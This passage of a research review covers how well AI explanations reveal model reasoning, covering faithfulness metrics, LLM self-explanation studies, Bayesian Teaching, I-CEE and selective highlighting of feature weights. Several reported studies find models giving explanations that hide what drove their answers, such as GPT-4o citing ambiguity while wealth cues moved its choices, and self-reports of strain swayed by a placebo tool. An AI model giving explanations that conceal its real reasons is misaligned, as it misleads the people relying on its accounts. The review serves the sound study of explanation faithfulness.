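CE = average of D_KL(P′ ‖ P),

where P is the spread of answers to the original question, P′ is the spread after a change, and D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical. The second score, EE, is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts, so a model scores well if it often cites what moves its answers and rarely cites what doesn't.

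One question described a rich man checking the oven temperature for a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with the measurements. It asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o produced these scores:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

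GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose one of the men, explaining that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the one asking for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. Training against stereotypes had probably taught it to refuse when a question mentions social status, but its explanations didn't mention this.

On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the estimates are imprecise, and GPT-3.5's true score on the stereotype questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid caution.

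These results conflict less with those of Mayne and colleagues than they seem to. The stereotype questions came from a set that other researchers designed to get models to rationalise prejudice. When Mayne and colleagues tried NSG on a related set of questions, two models scored only 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations are evidently much less informative about social and ethical judgements than about most of the medical and business predictions.

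### Simulated users and real ones

The predictors in these experiments stand in for human readers. Poché and colleagues found that language models could predict much of a classifier's output without any explanation, and that explanations changed few of their predictions. Telling the models to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate. In earlier work, Poché had replaced labels such as "surgeon" with "Class_0" to try to stop the models from solving the task directly. But the 2026 paper showed that when labels are hidden this way, an "explanation" that merely named the hidden class outscored every real explanation method, because it revealed what each label meant.

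NSG avoids much of this criticism because it subtracts a baseline. If a predictor ignores the explanation and gets 70 of 100 cases right by solving the task itself, it will get the same 70 right without the explanation, so NSG will be zero. Direct solving therefore can't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found. It can hide gains, though, because NSG will be zero even for a useful explanation if the predictor ignores it.

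A baseline also can't show why an explanation helped. Without explanations, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Any text that makes the first answer look well founded could produce some of this improvement, even if it doesn't give the real reasons. Borrowed explanations should have this effect too, so the extra 1.7 to 4.3 points from a model's own explanations are the best evidence that those explanations contain information about the model itself.

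The score also depends on which model reads the explanations. Based on the reported accuracies, explanations removed 34% of Qwen3-32B's prediction errors but only 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's, since Flash could already predict the other models fairly well without them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people as well as language models to predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, equivalent to an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

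Language models playing the same role gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The comparison is not quite fair, because these simulated users could decline to guess, and an explanation may have made them more willing to guess. They were also poor substitutes for the volunteers. On the questions that people also answered, the simulated and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

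The volunteers' written comments suggest why. The volunteers did best when GPT-4's explanation stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Before reading it, they often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. The predictors used by Mayne and colleagues tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting too many changes. An explanation that corrects a simulated user's expectations may therefore not correct a person's. The human study was small and used an older model, so its 5% is uncertain, but it is the only one of these figures that comes from people.

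### Doubts about testing self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Most of these tests edit the input and measure the effect on the output. This assumes that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, and that each part of the input contributes separately. But a language model may give different answers on different runs, change its answer because a comma is missing, or answer from memory after an experimenter removes the relevant words. Artificial inputs may also trigger refusals or contain patterns the model can exploit.

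NSG's design addresses several of these objections. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much error came from inconsistent answers, used realistic cases and let two details change together. When they reworded the instructions to Qwen3-32B in three ways, NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. They did not separately measure the effect of trivial changes such as punctuation, so that objection remains unaddressed.

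Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. The advantage of self-explanations over borrowed ones is weak evidence against this. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

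Models' reports about their own state are also open to doubt. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when the wording around a task changes but the task does not. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rate their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as relieving strain and returning them to a neutral state, but that did nothing.

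After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A plainly described status check had a much smaller effect. The tool's description accounted for most of the drop, and an instruction to ignore such language did not prevent it in Gemini or Grok. Szeider compares this to a placebo. The models' reports may have been false, or the description may have altered their internal state and they reported the change correctly. Either way, the ratings did not indicate progress on the task, which remained impossible.

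This experiment concerned feelings of strain, or at least words for them, rather than reasons for a decision, so it doesn't contradict the NSG results. But it gives a reason to distrust a model that reports growing confidence in its work after reading something encouraging.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to use as training examples, so two groups have instead observed what changes a model's answers and trained the model to report what they found.

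Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started by finding the most influential word in each text. They removed one word at a time and calculated

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w),

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, ŷ. For "I hate waking up early", the word might be "hate". They then trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain themselves in one of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would change. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit really did change the answer.

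Training made explanations more faithful in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the larger model classified the sentiment of tweets, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% for naming a word and from 30% to 60% for replacing one. The 26% is still low partly because removing a single word often doesn't change an answer. Even among the training examples for naming a word, only about 30% passed the test.

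The improvement carried over to new tasks mainly when the model explained its decisions by naming words. After training on tweets, the larger model's score rose by 7 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4 points on sorting news stories. The other two styles transferred poorly between tasks. But training in one style often improved the others on the same task, which suggests the models had learned more than a format.

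In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for explaining their answers faithfully. They inserted either a word or a biased hint into a question. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to say that Jordan wanted credit, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. The reward was 1 when the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions had not changed the answer, so a model could not succeed by always mentioning them.

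Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between whether an inserted word or hint changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. With inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The best score with biased hints was 0.664, but the paper gives the same figures for hints under two different kinds of training, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on. Training the models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer did not work as well. They learned to predict this but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations.

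The reinforcement-trained models kept their gains on unseen datasets, with scores up to 0.691, but did much worse with a different kind of insertion. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.178 on biased hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. The training therefore seems to teach models to disclose the kind of influence they were trained on, with at most weak transfer to other kinds.

The gains may also be partly illusory. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, and they never updated the record. A model could therefore score higher by changing its decisions to match the old record, without explaining them any better. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. This reduces false claims but may leave out context a reader needs. Neither group tested whether people could predict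 the models any better after training.

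## Bayesian Teaching: choosing examples by simulating the learner

Bayesian Teaching simulates a person, called the learner, who is trying to predict a model, then chooses the explanation most likely to lead the learner to the right prediction. By contrast, a language model writes its self-explanation first, and researchers then check whether it helps anyone predict the model.

### The teaching rule

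The idea comes from research on how people teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of teaching someone what "even numbers" means. A person drawing even numbers at random from a finite list is as likely to get {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but the second set is much better for teaching. Suppose the learner considers only two meanings, "always 2" and "any even number up to 202", and at first thinks them equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives "any even number" a probability of about one in a million after {2, 2, 2}, and a probability of 1 after {2, 18, 202}.

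Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, state the rule for explanations as

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′),

where the sum runs over every explanation the system could give. The rule has four parts:

- The target inference, Θ, is what the user should conclude about the model, such as that it labelled a certain photograph "flagpole".
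- The explanation, x, is what the user sees, such as a few example photographs.
- The learner model, P_L(Θ | x), estimates how likely the user is to reach Θ after seeing x.
- The teacher model, P_T(x | Θ), gives the probability of choosing x to teach Θ.

The term P(x) lets a designer favour some explanations in advance, such as shorter ones. If P(x) is the same for every explanation, the probability of showing one is proportional to the probability that the learner reaches the target after seeing it.

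Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every explanation method has a learner model, even if its designers never wrote one down. In LIME's, for example, the reader adds up feature weights, but Rawshan and colleagues found that some readers don't. Once researchers state the learner model, they can test it against real people.

### Choosing four photographs

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied the rule to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and photographs from ImageNet. People had to predict which of two labels the network had given a photograph. In one case, the network had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", so the program had to find two photographs of flagpoles and two of barns that would lead a person to predict that label.

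The learner has to draw conclusions from four photographs, which an ordinary ResNet-50 is not built to do. The researchers therefore replaced its last layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that treats each category as a cloud of points. The earlier layers turn every photograph into a point. The new layer then calculates f(d | τ), the probability of finding photograph d where it is if it belongs to the same cloud as a pair of examples, τ. The learner chooses the network's label with probability

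f_L = f(d | flagpoles) / [f(d | flagpoles) + f(d | barns)].

If the two flagpoles make the photograph three times as probable as the two barns do, f_L is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Replacing the barns with ones that look less like the photograph might raise the ratio to nine and f_L to 0.9.

Each case had about 10¹¹ possible sets of four photographs. The program scored about a million of them and counted a set as helpful if f_L was above 0.8. For this part of the study, the network being explained also had the new last layer. It used the same settings as the learner but was trained on roughly 100,000 photographs.

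### Choosing pixels

The same rule can choose parts of a photograph. The explanation is a mask that hides some pixels, and the learner is the original ResNet-50, which receives only the visible pixels. A mask gets a high probability if the network still gives its label.

The single best mask can be a poor explanation. In a photograph of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals one fish may be enough for the label "goldfish". Yang, Vong and colleagues therefore averaged 1,000 random masks, weighting each by the probability that the network gave the label:

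average mask = Σ m_i g_i / Σ g_i,

where m_i is a mask and g_i the network's probability for the label when it sees the photograph through that mask. Suppose there were only two masks. One reveals a weathervane and gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.6, and the other reveals the house and gives it 0.2. The weathervane's pixels then score 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the house's score 0.25.

This is the formula used by RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), an existing saliency method. The two methods differ only in how they generate the random masks. The equivalence gives RISE a new interpretation, but also means that the maps are made without a model of a person, because the "learner" is the network itself.

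### The experiment

The researchers recruited 656 people online and excluded 25 for answering too quickly. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant predicted, without feedback, which of two labels the robot would choose for each of 150 photographs.

The experiment had 15 conditions. Participants saw helpful examples, examples of mixed quality, or no examples. They also saw either a coloured saliency map, a map that blurred the unimportant pixels, or no map. The two categories had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B". Participants without examples always saw the real names, because otherwise they could only guess.

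The network had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For the misclassified photographs, the two options were the true label and the network's wrong label. The researchers used this set-up to look for belief projection. Someone who always knows the true label and assumes that the network will choose it too would predict all 50 successes and none of the 100 errors, for an overall fidelity of 50/150, or 33%. Guessing would score 50% on both kinds of photograph.

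| | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and maps (66 people) | Perfect belief projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% | 0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% | 33% |

Without explanations, people behaved more like the belief projector than like someone guessing. Explanations helped them predict the network's errors but made them somewhat worse at predicting its successes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked by reducing belief projection.

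People doubted the network more often when they saw explanations, but this may mainly reflect greater caution. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate caution from the ability to tell the network's errors from its successes. Calculated from the averages in the table, the score for this ability rose only slightly, from 0.60 without explanations to 0.65 with them, where zero means no ability.

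The overall gain also depends on the unusually high number of errors. If the same percentages held for a network that was wrong on a fifth of photographs, explanations would lower overall fidelity from about 75% to 72%. They would raise it only if the network was wrong more than about 36% of the time. Someone auditing a medical system might still accept the lower overall fidelity, because missing an error can do far more harm than doubting a correct answer.

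### What the maps and the examples did

The maps and the examples had different effects. Across all conditions, saliency maps raised the odds of correctly predicting the network's errors by about 50% and lowered the odds of correctly predicting its successes by about 40%. A map can expose a mistake by showing that the network concentrated on something odd, such as the weathervane on a barn.

Showing examples made no significant difference on average. When the network was right, however, helpful examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with mixed ones. The difference was not significant when the network was wrong. The mixed examples, which the paper calls random, were a weak baseline because the researchers chose them to have f_L scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of the sets would have led the learner to the wrong prediction.

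That spread let the researchers test whether the learner could predict which examples would mislead people. When the network was right, people predicted better if f_L was high and worse if it was low. When the network was wrong, f_L had no relation to how well people did. The researchers say Bayesian Teaching can predict which explanations help and which do harm, but the evidence supports this only for the network's successes, which were a third of the trials. The other two thirds were the network's errors, where projection misleads people.

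In a separate study, 74 people saw a photograph with its category and judged which of two pairs of examples had influenced the network more. They chose the helpful pair over a random pair 53.1% of the time, and over a deliberately misleading pair 64.1% of the time. The preference was stronger for unfamiliar categories. These results show that the simulated learner's ratings partly match people's sense of a good example. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, they are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, because nobody measured which pair had actually influenced the network more.

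Familiarity also affected the main experiment. Seven raters measured it by judging whether they could match each pair of labels to the right photographs. When the categories were familiar, people predicted the network's successes better and its errors worse, as we would expect if they were projecting their own answers. Someone who can easily tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier expects the network to manage it too. Saliency maps and examples each weakened both effects. Examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the network was right, perhaps because they taught people what the categories looked like.

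*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) used Bayesian Teaching to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from chest X-rays. Participants could reliably predict the AI's diagnosis, even after the analysis accounted for their own diagnoses. But they mostly decided whether to certify the AI's diagnosis by whether they agreed with it. This last result comes from only six people, but it suggests that someone can learn to predict an AI's judgement and still rely on their own when deciding whether to accept it, which is reasonable for a person who can make the diagnosis unaided.

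### Projection or trust

People in the ImageNet experiment might have expected correct labels because they thought the network was accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves. They also expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People who know the right answer will predict it whether they are projecting their own knowledge onto the network or trusting the network to find the answer. Familiarity can't distinguish these explanations, because people who trust the network also need to know the right answer to predict it.

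Questions without a right answer can separate them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus for close predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average person's choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices.

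He and colleagues describe these as two kinds of projection. Let a be a person's own choice, ā the average person's choice, and b the amount by which the AI's choice differs from ā. The person's prediction is

ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb.

A higher ρ means people project their own preferences more, and a lower r means they assume more strongly that the AI is like people in general. Suppose a woman would give $20 to charity, the average person $40 and the AI $70. If she understood the AI perfectly, ρ would be 0 and r would be 1, and she would predict that the AI would give $70. With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, she predicts 10 + 20 + 6 = $36.

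People showed both kinds of projection, so trust in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain why they project. They projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people. Those with more experience of generative AI did not project noticeably less or predict more accurately, so using these systems may not be enough to correct the mistake.

Projection can also lead people to delegate too much. In He and colleagues' theoretical model, making an AI better aligned can leave some users worse off, because they respond by handing over decisions they should have kept. People with unusual preferences may do better than others, since they are less likely to assume the AI shares them.

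### How people read a saliency map

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) model a reader who projects their own beliefs onto the network, which the learner in the ImageNet experiment did not do. They propose that people start by expecting the network to choose the label they would choose. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose map is more similar.

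For a photograph x, a saliency map e and a possible label c, the theory gives the reader's belief as

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s_c)].

P(c | x) is how strongly the reader expects label c before seeing the map. The similarity s_c is 1 if the map has the same pattern as the one the reader would draw for c, and 0 if the two don't overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the map's support for a label falls as similarity decreases.

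The exponential comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalisation. As *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) explains, people become less likely to extend a property from one thing to another as the two seem less alike, and the decline is usually exponential. Shepard found this pattern with shapes, speech sounds and Morse code, and with colours in both people and pigeons.

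Suppose a photograph could show a toaster or a quill, and a reader gives a 70% chance that the network chose "toaster". The network's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.7 to the one she would draw for a quill. With λ = 4, the map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(4 × 0.5) = 7.4. Her belief in "quill" rises from 30% to

0.3 × 7.4 / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7) = 76%.

To test the theory, the researchers used 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50 had misclassified. One group of 41 people predicted the network's labels without explanations, and their answers supplied the starting expectations. Another 137 people marked the regions that mattered for one of the two labels, and the researchers averaged their drawings. A third group of 46 people predicted the labels while seeing the network's saliency maps. The researchers used the theory to predict this third group's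 answers, fitting only λ.

| | Without map | With map | With map, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Network wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

The researchers preregistered six hypotheses, and the data supported all of them. Three were that the theory would predict people's answers better than simpler or less natural versions: one that used only people's starting expectations, one that compared maps pixel by pixel, and one whose curve broke Shepard's law. For each comparison, the researchers fitted λ to 88 photographs and predicted the answers for the remaining one.

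The theory also predicted which photographs people would find hard. Its predicted fidelity for each photograph correlated with the measured fidelity at 0.86, though some of that match comes from the starting expectations, which the researchers had measured directly. The maps made people's predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs, and the theory could account for harmful maps as well as useful ones.

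The drawings are the weakest part of the test. The registered rule for discarding careless drawings would have removed 82% of participants in one group and 65% in the other, so the researchers relaxed it. The conclusions were the same under either rule. The two groups also got different instructions. People given the true label only had to enclose the object, while those given the other label had to enclose what they believed the robot had attended to.

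The theory predicts how people will read a map, but Yang and colleagues did not use it to choose the maps. If a program used it to choose from all possible maps, the formula would favour one resembling what people would draw for the network's label, even if the network had ignored those pixels. The program would therefore have to choose only from faithful maps, as with Jung and Nardelli's score.

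### I-CEE: examples for different kinds of expertise

The learners described so far represent a typical person. In *I-CEE*, Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) try to represent differences between people. If a network sorts pictures into red cylinders, orange cylinders, red cubes and orange cubes, someone who notices only colour needs examples that draw attention to shape, and vice versa.

I-CEE, short for Image Classification Explanations tailored to User Expertise, works in three steps:

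1. It finds a set of patterns, which the paper calls concepts, in the network's internal activity. For real photographs it used 64.
2. The user labels some images. I-CEE gives the user a weight from 0 to 1 for each concept, multiplies the network's concept scores by these weights, and adjusts the weights until the altered network gives the user's labels.
3. It uses the altered network as a simulated user and picks the images with the highest value of g(y | x) − g(y | x, e).

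Here g(y | x) is the simulated user's confidence in the network's label y for the image x. The second term is the same confidence after a saliency map e has dimmed the pixels that mattered less to the network. If confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the image scores 0.5.

The researchers base this score on the hypercorrection effect, a finding in psychology that people learn more from correcting mistakes they were confident about. The formula doesn't quite measure confident mistakes. If the simulated user gives the network's label a probability of only 0.1 both with and without the map, the user is confidently wrong, but the image scores zero.

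In simulations with the coloured shapes, each user learned to predict the network well from examples chosen for them, and poorly from examples chosen for the other user. I-CEE clearly beat Bayesian Teaching on German traffic signs. On birds, it did best once there were at least 24 examples, a fifth of the training images. On a set of small, blurry photographs, two methods designed for choosing a machine's training examples did better than I-CEE. The researchers think the saliency maps for those photographs were too vague.

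They then tested I-CEE on 100 people. Half saw 20 examples chosen by I-CEE, and the other half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching. Participants then predicted the network's labels for 15 images from four similar categories. On traffic signs, I-CEE improved their accuracy by 11.5%, a statistically significant difference. On birds, the overall difference was not significant. On the six bird pictures that the network had misclassified, people scored 46.3% with I-CEE and 40.3% with Bayesian Teaching, or about 2.8 pictures compared with 2.4.

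The human study did not test personal tailoring, because Rong and colleagues never fitted the weights to any of the 100 participants. They fitted the weights to an invented user who treated the four categories as two, then had participants study the two merged categories so that they would think like that user. Everyone in the I-CEE group received the same examples. Their version of Bayesian Teaching was also weaker than the original, because it did not choose contrasting examples from an alternative category. The traffic-sign result is still encouraging, but it shows only that examples chosen for one preset misunderstanding can help people who have just learned that misunderstanding.

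Fitting the weights to real users would require collecting enough labels from them, and Rong and colleagues leave open how many. A user who has to label hundreds of birds before receiving an explanation may give up.

### A network in place of a person

There are some reasons to use a neural network as a stand-in for a person looking at photographs. ResNet-50 learned from labels that people supplied, and in the 2021 experiment people's predictions were better for categories that were easy for the network. But the match was much weaker when the network was wrong, and the 2022 paper acknowledges that the earlier learner's predictions correlated only weakly with people's.

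This may be because the learner shares most of its components with the network it is helping to explain. If that network represents a barn as similar to flagpoles, so does the learner, and four photographs are easily enough to make the learner choose "flagpole", while a person still sees a barn.

The learner also treats the two labels as equally likely before it sees the examples, while people start out favouring the true one. Without explanations, people chose the network's wrong label 32.5% of the time. Examples that bring an undecided learner to 80% favour that label by four to one, so for someone starting at 32.5% they should raise the figure to

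0.325 × 4 / (0.325 × 4 + 0.675) = 66%.

People given helpful examples and saliency maps reached only 44%. Adding belief projection to the learner would therefore bring it closer to people, but it would still learn far more from four photographs than they do.

Newer AI models might make better stand-ins for people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested 14 models that process both images and text. One test drew on an experiment in which people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. People who saw what would have changed each answer later scored 63.6%, compared with 61.4% for those who saw causal explanations and 59.0% for those who saw neither. For 13 of the 14 models, the explanations' effects on the model correlated positively with their effects on people, and for 11 of these the correlation was clearly above zero. This is promising for comparing types of explanation, but choosing examples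 for one photograph requires much finer predictions. Poché and colleagues' warning also applies, since a capable model may solve the task without using the explanation.

### One learner for everyone

Bayesian Teaching tailors explanations in a broad sense, because it uses a user model to choose which examples to show. But when it simulates only one learner, everyone who asks about the same photograph gets the same examples, chosen to suit a typical person. In the 2021 experiment, people who received explanations varied more in how well they predicted the network than those who did not, so some benefited much more than others.

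Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one learner will rarely suit all users. They suggest separate learners for groups such as engineers and clinicians, though these learners could share the rest of the system. Each learner would need to be tested against members of its group, on harmful explanations as well as helpful ones. Group learners would take less work than fitting a learner to every individual, but they would miss differences within a group.

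A simpler approach would be to ask users which categories they know. A dog breeder could get a saliency map, which would help her notice when the network was using the wrong part of a terrier to classify it. Someone who had never heard of a silky terrier could get photographs of both breeds. The 2021 results suggest this could work, but the familiarity scores came from seven separate raters rather than the participants, so the results can't show whether it would work for individual users.

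## Selective explanations: predicting which reasons a user finds relevant or surprising

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people usually pick one or two causes from a very long chain when they explain something. One of its examples is a story that psychologists wrote about a fatal car crash, which is only a few paragraphs long but contains over 20 events and 30 causes. When readers completed the sentence "if only...", they tended to name whatever was unusual, such as the route if the victim had taken a different one home that day, or the time if he had left work early.

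The listener's knowledge matters too. In another experiment that Miller describes, people read a police report about an assault and explained the assault to another person. They tended to give a single unusual cause that they thought the listener didn't know about.

Irrelevant details in an explanation can weaken the effect of the relevant ones. When people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied, irrelevant details about him made their predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, so people had apparently assumed that anything they were told was relevant. A list of feature weights from LIME or SHAP can cause the same problem, because it often includes irrelevant words such as "was" and "movie".

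### The belief prediction model

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to make feature weights selective in the way human explanations are. Their users judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language network. The researchers trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of new reviews correctly. LIME picked the ten most important words in each review. The display coloured words blue if they supported a positive verdict and red if a negative one, with darker shades for larger weights.

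The method then works in four steps:

1. A program picks ten sample reviews whose important words also appear in many other reviews.
2. The user marks which words are relevant to judging each sample. In the open-ended version she writes the words down herself. In the critique version she agrees or disagrees with each word that LIME highlighted.
3. These answers train a belief prediction model, which estimates whether the user would find any given word relevant.
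4. For each new review, LIME picks ten words as usual, and the display greys out those that the belief prediction model rates as irrelevant.

The belief prediction model is a logistic regression:

P(relevant | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + β · v_w))).

Here v_w is a list of 100 numbers that describes how people typically use the word w, β is a list of 100 learned weights, and b is a constant. Words with similar uses have similar lists, so if a user marks "excellent" as relevant, the model will probably predict that "superb" is relevant too. Lai and colleagues chose a simple model because each user supplies only about 100 labels.

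The model also needs examples of irrelevant words, and the researchers used randomly chosen unmarked words for these. They did not use the words that users rejected in the critique version, because users often rejected a word only for having the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole.

One weakness is that the model treats a word the same way in every review. "Not" and "no" were among the words it greyed out most often, although "not" reverses the meaning of "good" in "not good". It also often greyed out "best" in the open-ended version and "bad" in the critique version, though few people would call either word irrelevant to a film review.

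### Three goals, and whose judgement to use

Relevance is only one possible goal. A system could also select for abnormality, meaning reasons that would surprise the user, or for changeability, meaning reasons that the user could do something about. *Selective Explanations* matches these goals to different uses:

| Use | Goal | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Relevance | Which words matter for judging this review? |
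| Auditing a reoffending model for bias | Relevance | Which features matter for making unfair predictions? |
| Debugging a classifier | Abnormality | Which features should the model not rely on? |
| Finding new patterns in sales data | Abnormality | Which features are you unsure how to interpret? |
| Helping a refused loan applicant | Changeability | Which features could you change most easily? |

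The wording of the question matters, especially for the audit. An auditor who thinks race has nothing to do with reoffending would mark race as irrelevant to the decision, and the system would then play down the feature she was looking for. She has to mark which features are relevant to unfairness instead.

The judgements can come from the user, from a panel of similar people or from experts. Asking the user accounts for individual differences but gives her extra work. A panel spares her the work, but everyone gets the same selection, as with the single simulated learner in Bayesian Teaching. Experts may be the best choice when users don't know enough about the task to say what matters.

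### What the experiments found

The first experiment used each person's own judgements. Of its 118 participants, one group saw LIME's ordinary highlighting, a second gave open-ended input and a third critiqued the highlighting. Everyone then judged the same 20 reviews with the classifier's help. The classifier was wrong about half of them, far more often than usual, so that the researchers could measure over-reliance, the share of its wrong answers that people accepted.

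Selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, and the open-ended group did slightly worse than the others. That group had supplied an average of 11.1 different words, compared with 51.9 in the critique group, and the ten words it chose most often were all positive. Both groups that gave input rated the AI as more useful than the control group did and said they understood it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding.

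People's mistakes were mostly on two of the 20 reviews, so Lai and colleagues suspected that this set was unrepresentative. Their second experiment, with 161 new participants, used random reviews for two of its four groups, and the classifier was again wrong half the time. These participants didn't have to provide input, because the belief prediction model learned from the majority opinion of the first experiment's critique group.

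| Random reviews | Ordinary highlighting | Selective highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Accepted the classifier's right answers | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Accepted its wrong answers (over-reliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The middle row follows from the other two, since half of the classifier's answers were wrong. The improvements in accuracy and over-reliance were statistically significant. Participants again said they understood the classifier better, but this time their workload and how useful they found the AI did not change significantly. The changes in those two measures in the first experiment therefore probably came from giving input rather than from seeing selective explanations.

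For the other two groups, who judged the original 20 reviews, selective highlighting again made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. The benefit therefore appeared in one of two comparisons, each with about 40 people per group. It would also be smaller in ordinary use. If the same percentages held for a classifier that was right 85.2% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

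These results are encouraging for selection but provide little evidence about tailoring to individuals. The version that worked relied on a panel, and nobody tested personal selections on random reviews. Every group also saw some highlighting. Earlier research found that highlighting can increase over-reliance even when the task involves film reviews, so greying out words may have partly undone harm from the highlighting.

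Lai and colleagues attribute the improvement to greying out many words that had misled the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, the share of coloured words supporting the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. This would help people judge the review, but it doesn't show that they understood the classifier better. The participants only rated their own understanding and never predicted the classifier's answers. Such ratings were a poor guide to understanding in Baer and colleagues' heatmap study.

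### Hiding, greying out and adding highlights

Lai and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension between selectivity and faithfulness". If a classifier relies on a word that its user considers irrelevant, removing that word from the explanation makes it easier to read but less informative about the classifier. They describe three ways to display the selection, which differ in how much of the explanation is removed.

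One review in the experiment's instructions praises a series based on a Sarah Waters novel. The display highlights "excellent", "superbly", "joy" and "Hawes", the surname of one of the actors. Suppose the belief prediction model predicts that the user will find the first three words relevant but not the surname.

- If the display hides "Hawes", the reader sees three words of praise and concludes that the classifier responds to praise. She has no reason to suspect that an actor's name affects its verdict.
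- If the display greys out "Hawes", she can see that the name carried some weight. She can no longer see how much, or whether it counted for or against the film.
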